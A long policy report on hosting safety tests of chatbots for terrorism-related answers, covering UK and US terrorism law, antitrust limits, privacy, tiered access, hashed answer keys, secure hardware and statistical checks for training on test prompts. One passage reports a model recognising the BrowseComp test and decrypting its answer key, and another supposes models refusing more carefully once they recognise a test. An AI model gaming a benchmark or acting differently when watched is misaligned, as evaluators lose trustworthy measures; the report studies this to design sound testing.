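Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. The courts have narrowed the offence to information that by its nature gives practical help, which excludes a slogan or a railway timetable but almost certainly includes a chatbot's complete answer about explosives. Testers therefore take the greatest legal risk when they keep the answers they most need as evidence that a model failed.

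The Act gives a defence to anyone with a "reasonable excuse", such as journalism, academic research or not knowing what a document contained. Testers would struggle to claim ignorance, because they ask for dangerous information on purpose. Even if software sent every prompt and graded every answer, they would have reason to believe that some answers were dangerous. A university researcher can plead academic research, but a charity or an AI company would have to persuade a court that safety testing is an equally good excuse.

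A court could well agree, because the Act's examples are not a complete list. The defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the excuse, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In England and Wales, they also need the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent to bring a case. An honest tester is therefore unlikely to go to prison, but a small charity's trustees or insurers may not want to depend on a prosecutor's discretion.

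Passing the answer on could be an offence under the Terrorism Act 2006. The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* guidance summarises the offence as disseminating terrorist publications to encourage others to engage in terrorism. The Act also covers material that would be useful for an attack, if some recipients would understand that to be its main purpose. It applies to senders who are reckless about the effect as well as those who intend it.

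This offence has no general defence of reasonable excuse, so a tester would have to show that no offence had taken place. That should be easy if the tester sent a log securely to a developer's safety engineer, who would understand that it was meant to get a fault fixed. It would be much harder for a group that posted complete answers on its website to embarrass a company, because would-be attackers might read them.

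Taxonomies, scores and most prompts carry less risk, because they contain no practical instructions. Detailed grading rules might contain some.

The University of Edinburgh strongly advises staff and students to get ethics approval before they access extremist material, and to keep it in the university's secure storage. A host could adopt the same routine and record the purpose of each test, the few people who may open the answers and the date for deleting them. These records would not by themselves make possession lawful, but they would help to show that the host's excuse for it was genuine, as would having a university partner.

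### Why intent matters more in the United States

American law poses less risk to testers because the main offences depend on what a person intends or knows. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), it is a crime to teach or distribute information on making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. A tester who only stores an answer does not teach or distribute it, and one who sends it to a developer does distribute it, but without the criminal intent or knowledge. The statute also does not cover information about knives or ordinary guns.

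Two other statutes forbid "material support" for terrorism, which includes training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. Section 2339A applies to people who know or intend that their support will go towards a terrorist crime. Section 2339B applies to people who knowingly support a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist, even if they want to help only with its peaceful activities. Storing a chatbot's answer does not support anyone. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court distinguished work done for a designated group, or in coordination with it, from independent speech about it. A published report on chatbots is independent speech. However, a host would take a real risk if it paid a current member of such a group to write realistic prompts.

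An international task force could lawfully keep a file of failed answers on a server in Virginia and still expose a colleague in London to prosecution for opening it, because section 58 covers viewing material online. The host could keep the answers in the United States and give its British staff only the grades, but then British terrorism experts could not check the grading. That would be a serious drawback if the task force had included British members for that expertise.

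### How Britain opened the way for tests of child-abuse imagery

Developers faced a harder form of this problem with child-abuse imagery. The obvious way to test whether a model will produce such imagery is to prompt it for some, but if it produces any, the tester has made an illegal image. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office accepted that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced significant legal risk. They could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that public safety organisations were in the same position.

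In November 2025 the UK government proposed a defence for authorised testers. According to MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025), the announcement gave as an example of an approved tester the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child-abuse images. Greenberg, in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, reported prematurely that the government had approved charities and technology firms to carry out tests, when Parliament had not yet passed the bill.

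The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, and the sections on testing came into force on 29 June. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the Secretary of State the power to create the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. A tester is protected only once regulations are in force and a minister has authorised that tester. Parliament does not vote on each authorisation.

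The Act does not restrict authorisation to particular kinds of organisation, so it could cover a developer, a charity or a team of civil servants. Authorised testers may test whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or investigate whether someone has built or adapted it to do so. The regulations can allow ministers to set conditions, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to cover the scheme's cost. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, an option the Home Office wanted in case an authorised tester failed to follow the safety rules. A separate offence of possessing AI models built or adapted to make child-abuse images has been enacted but was not among the provisions that came into force in June. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that the testing defence could let approved organisations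 hold such models to find out what they can do.

The scheme covers text as well as images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the government widened an earlier clause on image generators to include advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Act's list of offences therefore includes possessing a written manual on child abuse. This is the closest parallel to a terrorism test, where the dangerous output is usually text.

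### Do terrorism testers need a similar scheme?

The list contains no terrorism offence. Section 112 lets ministers change the list by regulations, and its wording looks wide enough for them to add section 58 of the Terrorism Act. But the Home Office told Parliament that it wanted the power in order to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. Using the power for bomb instructions would invite a legal challenge, so a separate clause in a new bill would be safer.

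A scheme for terrorism tests is also less urgent than the one for child-abuse imagery was. Terrorism law already recognises some legitimate reasons for holding dangerous text, and the London-based organisation Tech Against Terrorism has published two rounds of tests under its own name. A terrorism scheme would reduce uncertainty for people who are already testing, whereas the child-abuse imagery scheme allows tests that companies had largely been unable to run.

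However, the reasonable excuse defence in section 58 may not be enough. Scotland's new offence of possessing advice on child abuse has a similar defence of "legitimate reason", yet Parliament still let ministers protect authorised testers from that offence. It evidently thought that people who hold dangerous text for safety work could benefit from knowing in advance that they are within the law.

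Parliament could do this more simply by adding safety testing to the examples of a reasonable excuse in section 58. That would protect small groups without requiring them to apply or pay a fee. But anyone caught with bomb instructions could then claim to have been testing a chatbot, and the police would struggle to verify the claim, as the models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot did. Prior authorisation solves this problem because the police can check the claim against a list of authorised testers.

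The drawback of an authorisation scheme is that a minister would decide who may test. A charity that had embarrassed the government, or relied on foreign funding, might lose its authorisation or never get one. Academics and journalists might also worry that working without authorisation would make them look like criminals. If Parliament created a scheme, it could avoid much of this by making authorisation an extra protection and keeping the reasonable excuse defence for everyone else.

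### What American competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal without further inquiry, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A common safety test benefits customers by letting them compare products, and sharing its results is usually defensible.

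The best official support for this view is a 2014 statement on cyber security from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which both enforce competition law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to raise concerns, and distinguished it from sharing prices, costs, output, customers or strategic plans. A warning about a jailbreak is similar to technical threat information.

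Results for an unreleased model are more sensitive, because competitors can learn from them that a new product is nearly ready and may get some idea of how good it is. A host could avoid this by giving each developer only its own results before release and publishing everyone's scores afterwards.

In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew the joint guidelines that had explained for 24 years how they judged collaborations between competitors. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 for the withdrawal. The agencies said the guidelines did not account for technologies such as AI and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in law. They told companies to consult the statutes and past cases instead. The law stayed the same, but Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration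 Among Competitors* (2024) warned that the agencies now meant to review collaborations case by case.

The agencies have since considered a replacement. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* announced an inquiry in February 2026, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that the agencies extended the comment deadline to 21 May. The debate continued in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. In the meantime, the founders of a task force could submit their plan to the Department of Justice for a business review to learn whether the department would be likely to challenge it.

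Enforcers have been unenthusiastic about an exemption but fairly unconcerned about safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any leading AI laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held the post, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that the companies have more room to cooperate than the public debate suggests. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, was more suspicious of the companies' motives. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that large companies might use both to keep out competitors.

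Ferguson spoke after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver just to talk. Their positions are compatible, since Lehane was describing conversation, while Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate how fast they work.

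### Why an agreement to withhold models is riskier

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to withhold new models that fail a shared test. A developer that decides to do this alone is making an ordinary business decision, but competitors that promise one another to do it are agreeing to limit what they sell. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that enforcers could treat a similar promise, to slow development, as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing laws that protect joint research offer only partial protection.

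Lawyers disagree about how serious this risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the laboratories should have talked about building common safety protocols and presented any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law permits restrictions that are a necessary part of a legitimate collaboration.

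Lawrence's argument is strongest for a model that would help many people commit mass murder, and weaker for one that failed Tech Against Terrorism's October test because of a single answer. The less reliable the pass rule, the harder it would be for companies to justify withholding a product that fails it.

A common test could also make companies less ambitious. Carmakers that had worked together on technology to cut emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers would risk a similar penalty if they agreed to do no more than meet the test's pass mark.

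The table ranks some possible agreements by applying these principles. No court has ruled on any of them for AI safety tests.

| What the members agree to do | Likely legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak | Low | The information is technical and helps to protect users |
| Take a common test and publish the scores | Low | Customers can compare products |
| Show one another results for unreleased models | Medium | The results can reveal plans for new products |
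| Withhold every model that fails | High | Customers have fewer products to choose from |
| Refuse to host or sell other companies' failing models | High | Large companies could use the test to exclude small competitors |
| Do no more than the pass mark requires | Very high | Members stop competing on safety |

Refusing to host failing models carries a particular risk under competition law because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models and also run cloud services that offer other companies' models. In October, Tech Against Terrorism demanded that nobody offer or sell a failing model, which would affect the three companies in both roles. If they jointly agreed to this, a small developer shut out of all three services could complain of a boycott. A government could impose the same requirement by law without creating this risk, because the companies would be following the law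 rather than an agreement among themselves.

### The European rules

The European Union does have current guidance. The European Commission's horizontal guidelines, which it revised in 2023, explain how competition law applies to cooperation between competitors. Their chapter on standards fits a shared test well. An agreement on a standard will normally not restrict competition if:

- any competitor may take part in setting it
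- the procedure is transparent
- nobody has to comply with it
- everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A test that Mistral and smaller developers could help design and take on equal terms would probably meet these conditions, but a closed group of six American companies would find it harder to meet them. A binding promise to withhold models that fail the test would break the condition that compliance is voluntary, so the members would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

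The Commission is stricter about commercially sensitive information, above all future prices and plans. It suggests that companies combine their data so that no company's share can be identified, or have an independent third party handle it. A host that runs the test and keeps each developer's unreleased results from the others would already be filling that third-party role. Secret prompts should also be acceptable, provided the host hides them from every developer.

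### Privacy: invented users and real ones

A benchmark needs almost no personal data, because the host invents the users. The host would need to take care only if it based prompts on real conversations or named real people as targets. Changing the details would usually be enough, although a few unusual facts about a plot can identify a suspect even without a name.

Companies that want to warn one another about dangerous users have to share personal data. The best model for this again comes from child protection. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation, launched the Lantern programme. When a company finds an account that has broken its rules on child abuse, it can share signals such as a username, an email address or a web link. Other members use these signals to look for the same person on their own services. In the pilot, the file-storage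 company Mega shared links that helped Meta find and remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts.

To join Lantern, a company has to apply, pass a review, sign a legal agreement and have its staff trained. It must treat any signal it receives as a lead, investigate it independently and apply its own rules before acting. The Tech Coalition also commissioned an outside assessment of the programme's effect on human rights. These safeguards are stricter than those needed for a database of file hashes like GIFCT's, because Lantern's signals can include usernames, which can identify a person.

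Terrorism would be a harder subject for such a programme than child-abuse imagery. An image of child abuse is illegal almost everywhere and a trained reviewer can usually recognise one, whereas a question about a past bombing may come from a frightened commuter. If one company wrongly reports the commuter as a suspected terrorist, several others may start examining that person's private conversations.

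The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits what companies can share. It gives special protection to data that reveals religious or political beliefs, and information that someone supports a jihadist or neo-Nazi group may do so. It also restricts how private companies use data about criminal offences. A company would need a specific legal basis to tell competitors that it suspects someone of such support or offences, and a general wish to make AI safer would not be enough.

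The law is less clear in the United States. Federal law restricts communications providers from disclosing the contents of users' messages, but lets them tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens life. It is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as such a message. Either way, a company that thinks a user is about to attack has a much stronger legal basis for calling the police than for telling its competitors. Competitors may only need to know how the user got past the safeguards, which the company can explain without identifying the user.

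## What to share and what to withhold, with a lesson from gene synthesis

A host could lawfully publish most of a terrorism test, but some of the material would help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass the test. The host therefore has to decide who needs each kind of material and in what form. Researchers at Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2023, when they found a gap in the software that stops people from ordering DNA for dangerous proteins. They spent the next two years deciding whom to tell and how much to publish.

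### From the taxonomy to the harmful answers

The table runs roughly from the least dangerous material to the most dangerous.

| Material | Who needs it | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Everybody | Published, without technical detail |
| Grading rules | Everybody needs the general rules; graders and reviewers also need the marking guide for each prompt | General rules published, marking guides restricted |
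| Prompts | Developers, to practise; the host, to test | A few harmless examples published, a practice set for developers, the rest hidden |
| Scores by topic | Buyers, governments and developers | Broad subjects published after a delay, details only for the model's developer |
| Successful attack methods | Any developer whose model may have the weakness | A private warning at once, a general description after the repair |
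| Harmful answers | The few experts who check the grades | Read on the host's own system, then deleted |

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides a biological attack into five levels: categories, elements, tasks, queries and prompts. In a terrorism test, a category might be "concealing the group", an element "communications" and a task "choosing a messaging service". An attacker would learn nothing from these labels, but queries and prompts are closer to what an attacker would type. The host could therefore publish the top three levels of its taxonomy and restrict the other two.

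The levels also affect which scores a developer needs. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a model may fail three-quarters of the questions in a large, miscellaneous test and still be dangerous if its answers to the rest add up to full instructions for one task. A single percentage would hide this, so the host should give each developer its results task by task. The public needs less detail. An average across all models shows which subjects the industry handles badly without showing an attacker which model to use, as a named model's score on one narrow subject would.

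Grading rules need a similar split. Developers and critics should be able to read the general rules, such as when a warning followed by help counts as a failure. But the marking guides for individual prompts should be withheld, because together they would be close to an attack manual.

Most prompts are not dangerous in themselves, but anyone who learns a successful attack method can use it immediately. Every developer whose model may have the weakness needs a warning, including those outside the task force. Once the weakness is fixed, a general description is enough for researchers to learn from.

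The harmful answers are the most dangerous material to share and the least needed. Once an expert has confirmed the grade and the developer has had a chance to object, the host can keep the score and delete the answers. The engineer fixing the fault needs an example, but sending the hidden prompt would spoil it for future tests. The host could instead write a similar prompt that triggers the same failure, and the engineer could use it to reproduce the answer on the company's own system.

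A host could give the experts who must read the answers the kind of access described in SOMAR's *Data Access Application Guide*. SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan, holds data from a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Approved researchers can use the data only inside SOMAR's "virtual data enclave", a remote workspace. A terrorism expert could grade an answer in such a workspace without receiving a file. The workspace would not stop anyone from photographing the screen, and in Britain the expert would still need a reasonable excuse for viewing the text.

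The number of readers therefore matters as much as the technology. Suppose each person with access has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten readers and 63 per cent with 100.

### How Microsoft and its partners handled the gap in DNA screening

A laboratory that wants to make a protein usually orders the DNA for it from a specialist company, which uses software to screen the order for known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the software would not recognise it. They worked only with computer designs and did not make the protein.

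Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the team asked two leading suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test their own screening. Thousands of designs passed undetected. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, puts the number of suppliers at four, perhaps because it counted the four screening tools that the team tested later.

Horvitz and Wittmann wrote an internal report, which *The Paraphrase Project* on Eric Horvitz's website dates to 27 October 2023. Horvitz recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that they showed it to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. The Tech reports that, at the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute it.

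The team then had to choose whom to bring in. Jake Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, helped set the rule that they could include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Such people already knew almost enough to be dangerous, so including them added little risk. The team also consulted Microsoft's security staff and borrowed a procedure from computer security, in which whoever finds an unknown flaw keeps it private until a fix is available.

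The group worked in confidence for ten months with suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity organisations. It tested the screening tools, wrote fixes and tested the tools again. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the repaired tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the designs that computer predictions suggested were most likely to work. An average can conceal a weak tool, since three tools that caught everything and a fourth that caught 88 per cent would also average 97. But the team measured how well the repaired tools worked, and the Frontier Model Forum has not publicly reported a similar measurement for any of its members' warnings.

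The public learned of the gap in stages. The preprint appeared in December 2024, about 14 months after the internal report. In October 2025, *Science* published the full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft says suppliers around the world had adopted the repairs by then.

The same team later put the four repaired tools through a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous designs and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but upgraded versions of both improved. They conclude that repaired tools work against the AI design software in wide use today, but warn that better design software could defeat sequence-based screening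 as a whole. They also cite laboratory experiments on harmless proteins, which suggest that current design software may not be good enough to produce a protein that evades the repaired tools and still works.

### What carries over to chatbots

Several features of the case would suit a terrorism task force. The researchers told the people who could repair the gap before telling the public, measured how well the repair worked, and tested again when they thought of a harder attack. An existing forum for suppliers, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, helped. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs it, told the Microsoft Research podcast that it brings together more than 40 companies and organisations from ten countries, some of them "diehard competitors". A researcher who found a new way to get chatbots to plan an attack would have no equally broad group to call, because the Frontier Model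 Forum has only six members.

But gene synthesis has a checkpoint that most terrorism lacks. A toxin designed on a computer can do no harm until somebody makes it, so suppliers could close the gap in their screening without changing the AI tools that had exposed it. An attacker who gets a plan for a stabbing from a chatbot can carry it out without going through any such screening.

A ten-month repair would also be too slow for a chatbot, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. Stripped models are never repaired, so a host that waited until every model was safe would never publish anything. It would need a deadline. Computer security researchers commonly give a company 90 days and then publish whether or not the company has acted. The task force's host could announce at that point that the fault exists but still withhold the wording.

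### Tiered access

Other scientists also could not check the work in the *Science* paper without data that might help somebody repeat it to cause harm. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes a consultation with government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that researchers could reproduce the results and build on them, while others wanted restraint.

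Their compromise was tiered access, which means releasing material in layers, with stricter checks on who may see the more dangerous ones. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, runs the system:

1. The researchers sort their data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the complete software.
2. A scientist who wants restricted material tells IBBIS their identity, employer and intended use.
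3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
4. If the committee approves, the scientist signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.

The arrangement also lets IBBIS release material once the risk has fallen, and provides for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work permanently. The endowment is worth copying, because a host that has one does not have to ask the companies it tests for next year's budget. *Science* accepted the system in place of full publication, and Horvitz believes no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. He gives no figures on how many scientists have applied or how long they waited.

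Other biosecurity groups also propose tiered access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes tiers for the tools themselves, with criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user and ways to verify users. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this framework with a proposal in *Science* for data on pathogens. Both proposals would leave most material open and reassess the restrictions regularly. An organisation that hosts terrorism safety tests should do the same, because restrictions are easy to add but take extra work to remove. Prompts that the host no longer uses could move to a lower tier unless they contain technical detail.

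Deciding which applicants are legitimate would be harder for terrorism than for biology. A committee can usually tell a working biologist from an impostor by checking their laboratory and its publications. Journalists, charity workers and former extremists can also have good reason to study terrorist misuse of AI, but many of them have no university post. A committee that relied on affiliation would exclude some of the people who know most about how terrorists talk. It would also have to avoid refusing applicants because they criticise the benchmark. The host could reduce both problems by having outsiders decide appeals and by publishing how many applications it refuses and why.

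### Hashed answers

Tiered access depends on a committee's judgement of each applicant. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes publishing a dangerous exam for anyone to use while keeping the answers secret. The method relies on hashes, the short fingerprints that GIFCT's members use for videos:

1. Experts write questions with short answers, and hash each answer together with its question.
2. Each expert answers the other experts' questions and hashes those answers too. An auditor compares the hashes and drops any question on which the experts disagree.
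3. The auditor publishes the questions in plain text, beside the hashed answers.
4. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes what the model says and looks for matches.

The developer learns whether the model gives the correct answers, but cannot read any that the model did not give. Even the auditor never sees the correct answers in plain text.

An attacker could still guess answers and hash each guess until one matched, so the method is safe only when the answer is obscure. To slow guessing down, Bricman uses a deliberately slow hash, which takes one core of an ordinary processor about a minute. A list of 10,000 possible answers would then take a week to try. But somebody who rented 100 cores would need less than two hours, and a yes-or-no question would take two minutes on a single core. An attacker could also ask an AI model which answers to try first.

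The answer also has to match exactly, so hashing would work for the standard name of a chemical but not for a paragraph of advice. Most of a terrorism test consists of requests for advice, plans or propaganda. The test also has to measure whether the model is willing to help, and a refusal has no secret answer to hash.

A more basic problem is that the questions stay readable, so a published list can point attackers to dangers they had not considered. Bricman cites evidence that militants took up biological weapons only after "the enemy drew their attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy the weapons were to make. He suggests adding many harmless questions as decoys, but concedes they would make the score less informative. Developers could also lie about their results, because they run the test themselves.

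Hashing is still useful for the narrower task of checking whether the test has changed. Before each round, the host could publish one hash of the complete set of hidden prompts. If a developer later suspected the host of changing the test to favour a competitor, an independent reviewer could hash the stored prompts and compare the result with the published hash, without anyone else having to read the prompts.

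Encrypting a published answer key is riskier than hashing it, because anyone with the decryption key, now including AI models, can read the answers. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's model identified that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted the answers. In corrections to the model's system card, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways when several copies worked together. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so its score fell only slightly, from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

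A model that searched the web and found its prompt in a published terrorism benchmark might recognise the test and refuse more carefully than it would with a real user, even though there is no useful answer key to copy. This is another reason not to publish prompts that the host still uses.

### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. It could let the host test a model without showing the developer the prompts or receiving the model's files. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, used such hardware for AI evaluation in 2023. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, consider that work too specialised and hard to reproduce, and built a more general version:

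1. The host and the developer each check a signed certificate, which proves that the sealed area is running the software they agreed on.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the host uploads the encrypted prompts and grading software.
3. The machine decrypts both inside the sealed area and runs the test.
4. It releases one overall result, with a signed record that ties the result to hashes of that exact model and test.

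Customers could later use the record to check whether the model they are using is the one that was tested. This would settle a dispute that arose after the CCDH study and the GAO audit, when companies replied that they had since changed their models.

The prototype produced only 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. This would be bearable for a small test. If a model gave 500-token answers to the 627 requests in Tech Against Terrorism's October round, the test would take about two days and cost $18. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost to about five times the ordinary price.

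Size is a bigger obstacle than speed. The prototype could only run Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in a compressed form. This version scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. The two versions seemed similarly safe, giving toxic answers to 12 and 13 of 500 prompts, but those counts are too small to show that a compressed model is a fair substitute. The largest commercial models would need many processors working together, which the hardware Schnabl and colleagues considered did not support.

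Both sides also have to trust the hardware manufacturer. In the prototype this was Amazon, which might be one of the companies taking the test. The test could run on several manufacturers' machines, so that nobody had to rely on one company's certificate. But each additional machine would hold a copy of the model and the prompts, and a flaw in any machine could expose both.

Releasing only one result would be too little for terrorism tests, because no expert could check a doubtful grade, and the developer would learn that the model had failed but not on which subjects. The host could have the machine also release scores by task and send the failed answers, encrypted, to one reviewer. Each extra output makes a leak more likely, so the developer and host would have to agree on the list of outputs in advance.

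### What developers see during a test

Until secure hardware can run the largest models, a host will have to test most closed models through their developers' interfaces, where the developers can see the prompts. Even an honest developer might save the prompts by accident, because it routinely keeps users' conversations for a time and may train on some of them.

The host can ask the developer to sign a contract to delete the prompts, keep them out of training and limit which staff may see them. OpenAI and Anthropic considered such a promise in their unfinished deal. An outside auditor could check the developer's deletion records, but nobody can prove that no copy survives.

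Retiring prompts after use requires less trust. Suppose the host writes 1,200 prompts at once, divides them at random into four sets of 300 and uses one set in each round. After each round, it gives the used set to the developers for practice. The sets are equally difficult on average, so the host can still compare results between rounds. The drawback is that experts must spend time writing new prompts every four rounds.

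Grading can also leak prompts. If the host sends the answers to another company's AI model for grading, that company receives the prompts, the answers and part of the grading rules. It may also compete with the developer whose model is being tested. The host should run its graders on its own machines, even if that means using a weaker model and paying people to check more of the results.

### Detecting training on the test

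Random sets also give the host a way to find out whether a developer has trained on the practice prompts. Suppose a model fails 2 per cent of 300 practice prompts and 8 per cent of 300 hidden ones, which makes six failures and 24. Over both sets, it fails 30 of 600, or 5 per cent. If the two sets were really equally hard for the model, the gap between them would vary by chance with a standard error of

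√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/300 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The actual gap of 6 points is about 3.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 times, so the model almost certainly handles the practice prompts better than equally difficult new ones. Smaller gaps need many more prompts:

| Failures on practice prompts | Failures on hidden prompts | Prompts in each set | Gap in standard errors |
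|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 300 | 3.4 |
| 2% | 4% | 300 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 4% | 3,000 | 4.5 |

In the second row, the model fails twice as often on hidden prompts, but the host could not rule out luck. The host also needs a high threshold if it tests many models, because among 134 honest models, about three would show a gap of two standard errors in the suspicious direction by chance.

The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Tech Against Terrorism's pilot used three versions of each request, and a model that refuses one version may well refuse the others. If the three versions always produced the same result, 300 prompts would provide only as much information as 100, and the gap would shrink from 3.4 standard errors to about 2.

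Even a clear gap does not prove cheating. Developers receive practice prompts so that they can find and correct faults, and a company that did so honestly but made its corrections too narrow would show the same gap. The host could report the gap to the developer, use only the hidden score and let the company try again with a fresh set. A developer that had also copied the hidden prompts would do equally well on both and show no gap, so the host should keep one of its random sets off every developer's servers until it needs a check.

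### Should published scores name the models?

A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils needs to know how it behaves, but the school can learn from an anonymous table only that some products are bad. The follow-up study of DNA screening has the same weakness. In one of the harder tests, the tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that this spread is a risk for suppliers choosing a tool, but they identify the tools only by number, so a supplier cannot tell from the paper which to avoid. Several of the authors work for companies that make or use screening tools, and those companies might not have taken part if the paper had named them.

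Naming developers also puts pressure on them. Meta and Google responded after CCDH and CNN published their results by product. Anonymous results can lead to repairs too, as the upgraded screening tools show, but the makers of those tools had joined the project voluntarily. Anonymous results put little pressure on a developer that ignores the task force.

The case against naming developers is that attackers can use a ranking to find the weakest model. GAO prevented this by using letters instead of names in its results. Naming could also discourage developers from submitting their models, and a wrong grade does more damage when the company is named.

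An overall ranking probably adds little to what a determined attacker can find out alone, since he can try several chatbots in an afternoon or download a model with its safeguards removed. The ranking could matter more to an impulsive person who would otherwise give up after a refusal, but nobody seems to have measured how many such people there are. A detailed table would be much more useful to both, because it could show that a model which refuses almost everything still answers questions about firearms.

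On balance, the host should name the models but publish less detail about each. Broad bands would be enough for most buyers and less misleading than exact rankings, since 300 prompts cannot reliably separate a model that fails 2 per cent of the time from one that fails 4 per cent. Developers of closed models should have a fixed period to correct serious faults before their names appear, so that a slow company cannot delay publication indefinitely. A large buyer that needs more detail, such as a school system, could ask the developer for its full results as a condition of the contract.

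Open-weight models need separate treatment, because delaying publication does not make copies already downloaded any safer. A bad score stays accurate for as long as people share the file, so publishing it permanently helps attackers find a weak model. It also warns businesses planning to build on the model, which can then add filters or choose another. The host could publish the band and the warning straight away, but leave out the subjects on which the model is weakest. It does not have the same reason to name individual copies stripped of their safeguards, because buyers who want a safe product are not considering them and a list would mainly help people looking for a model that never refuses.

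## A task force assembled from these cases

No existing body does everything a terrorism task force would have to do, but ten arrangements inside and outside AI have each done part of the job.

| Arrangement | Host | Who may join | Shared | Withheld | Who sees the results | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark | A non-profit | Nobody joins; the host picks the models | Taxonomy, on offer to developers | No stated rule on prompts | The public | Bad publicity, and calls to withhold the model |
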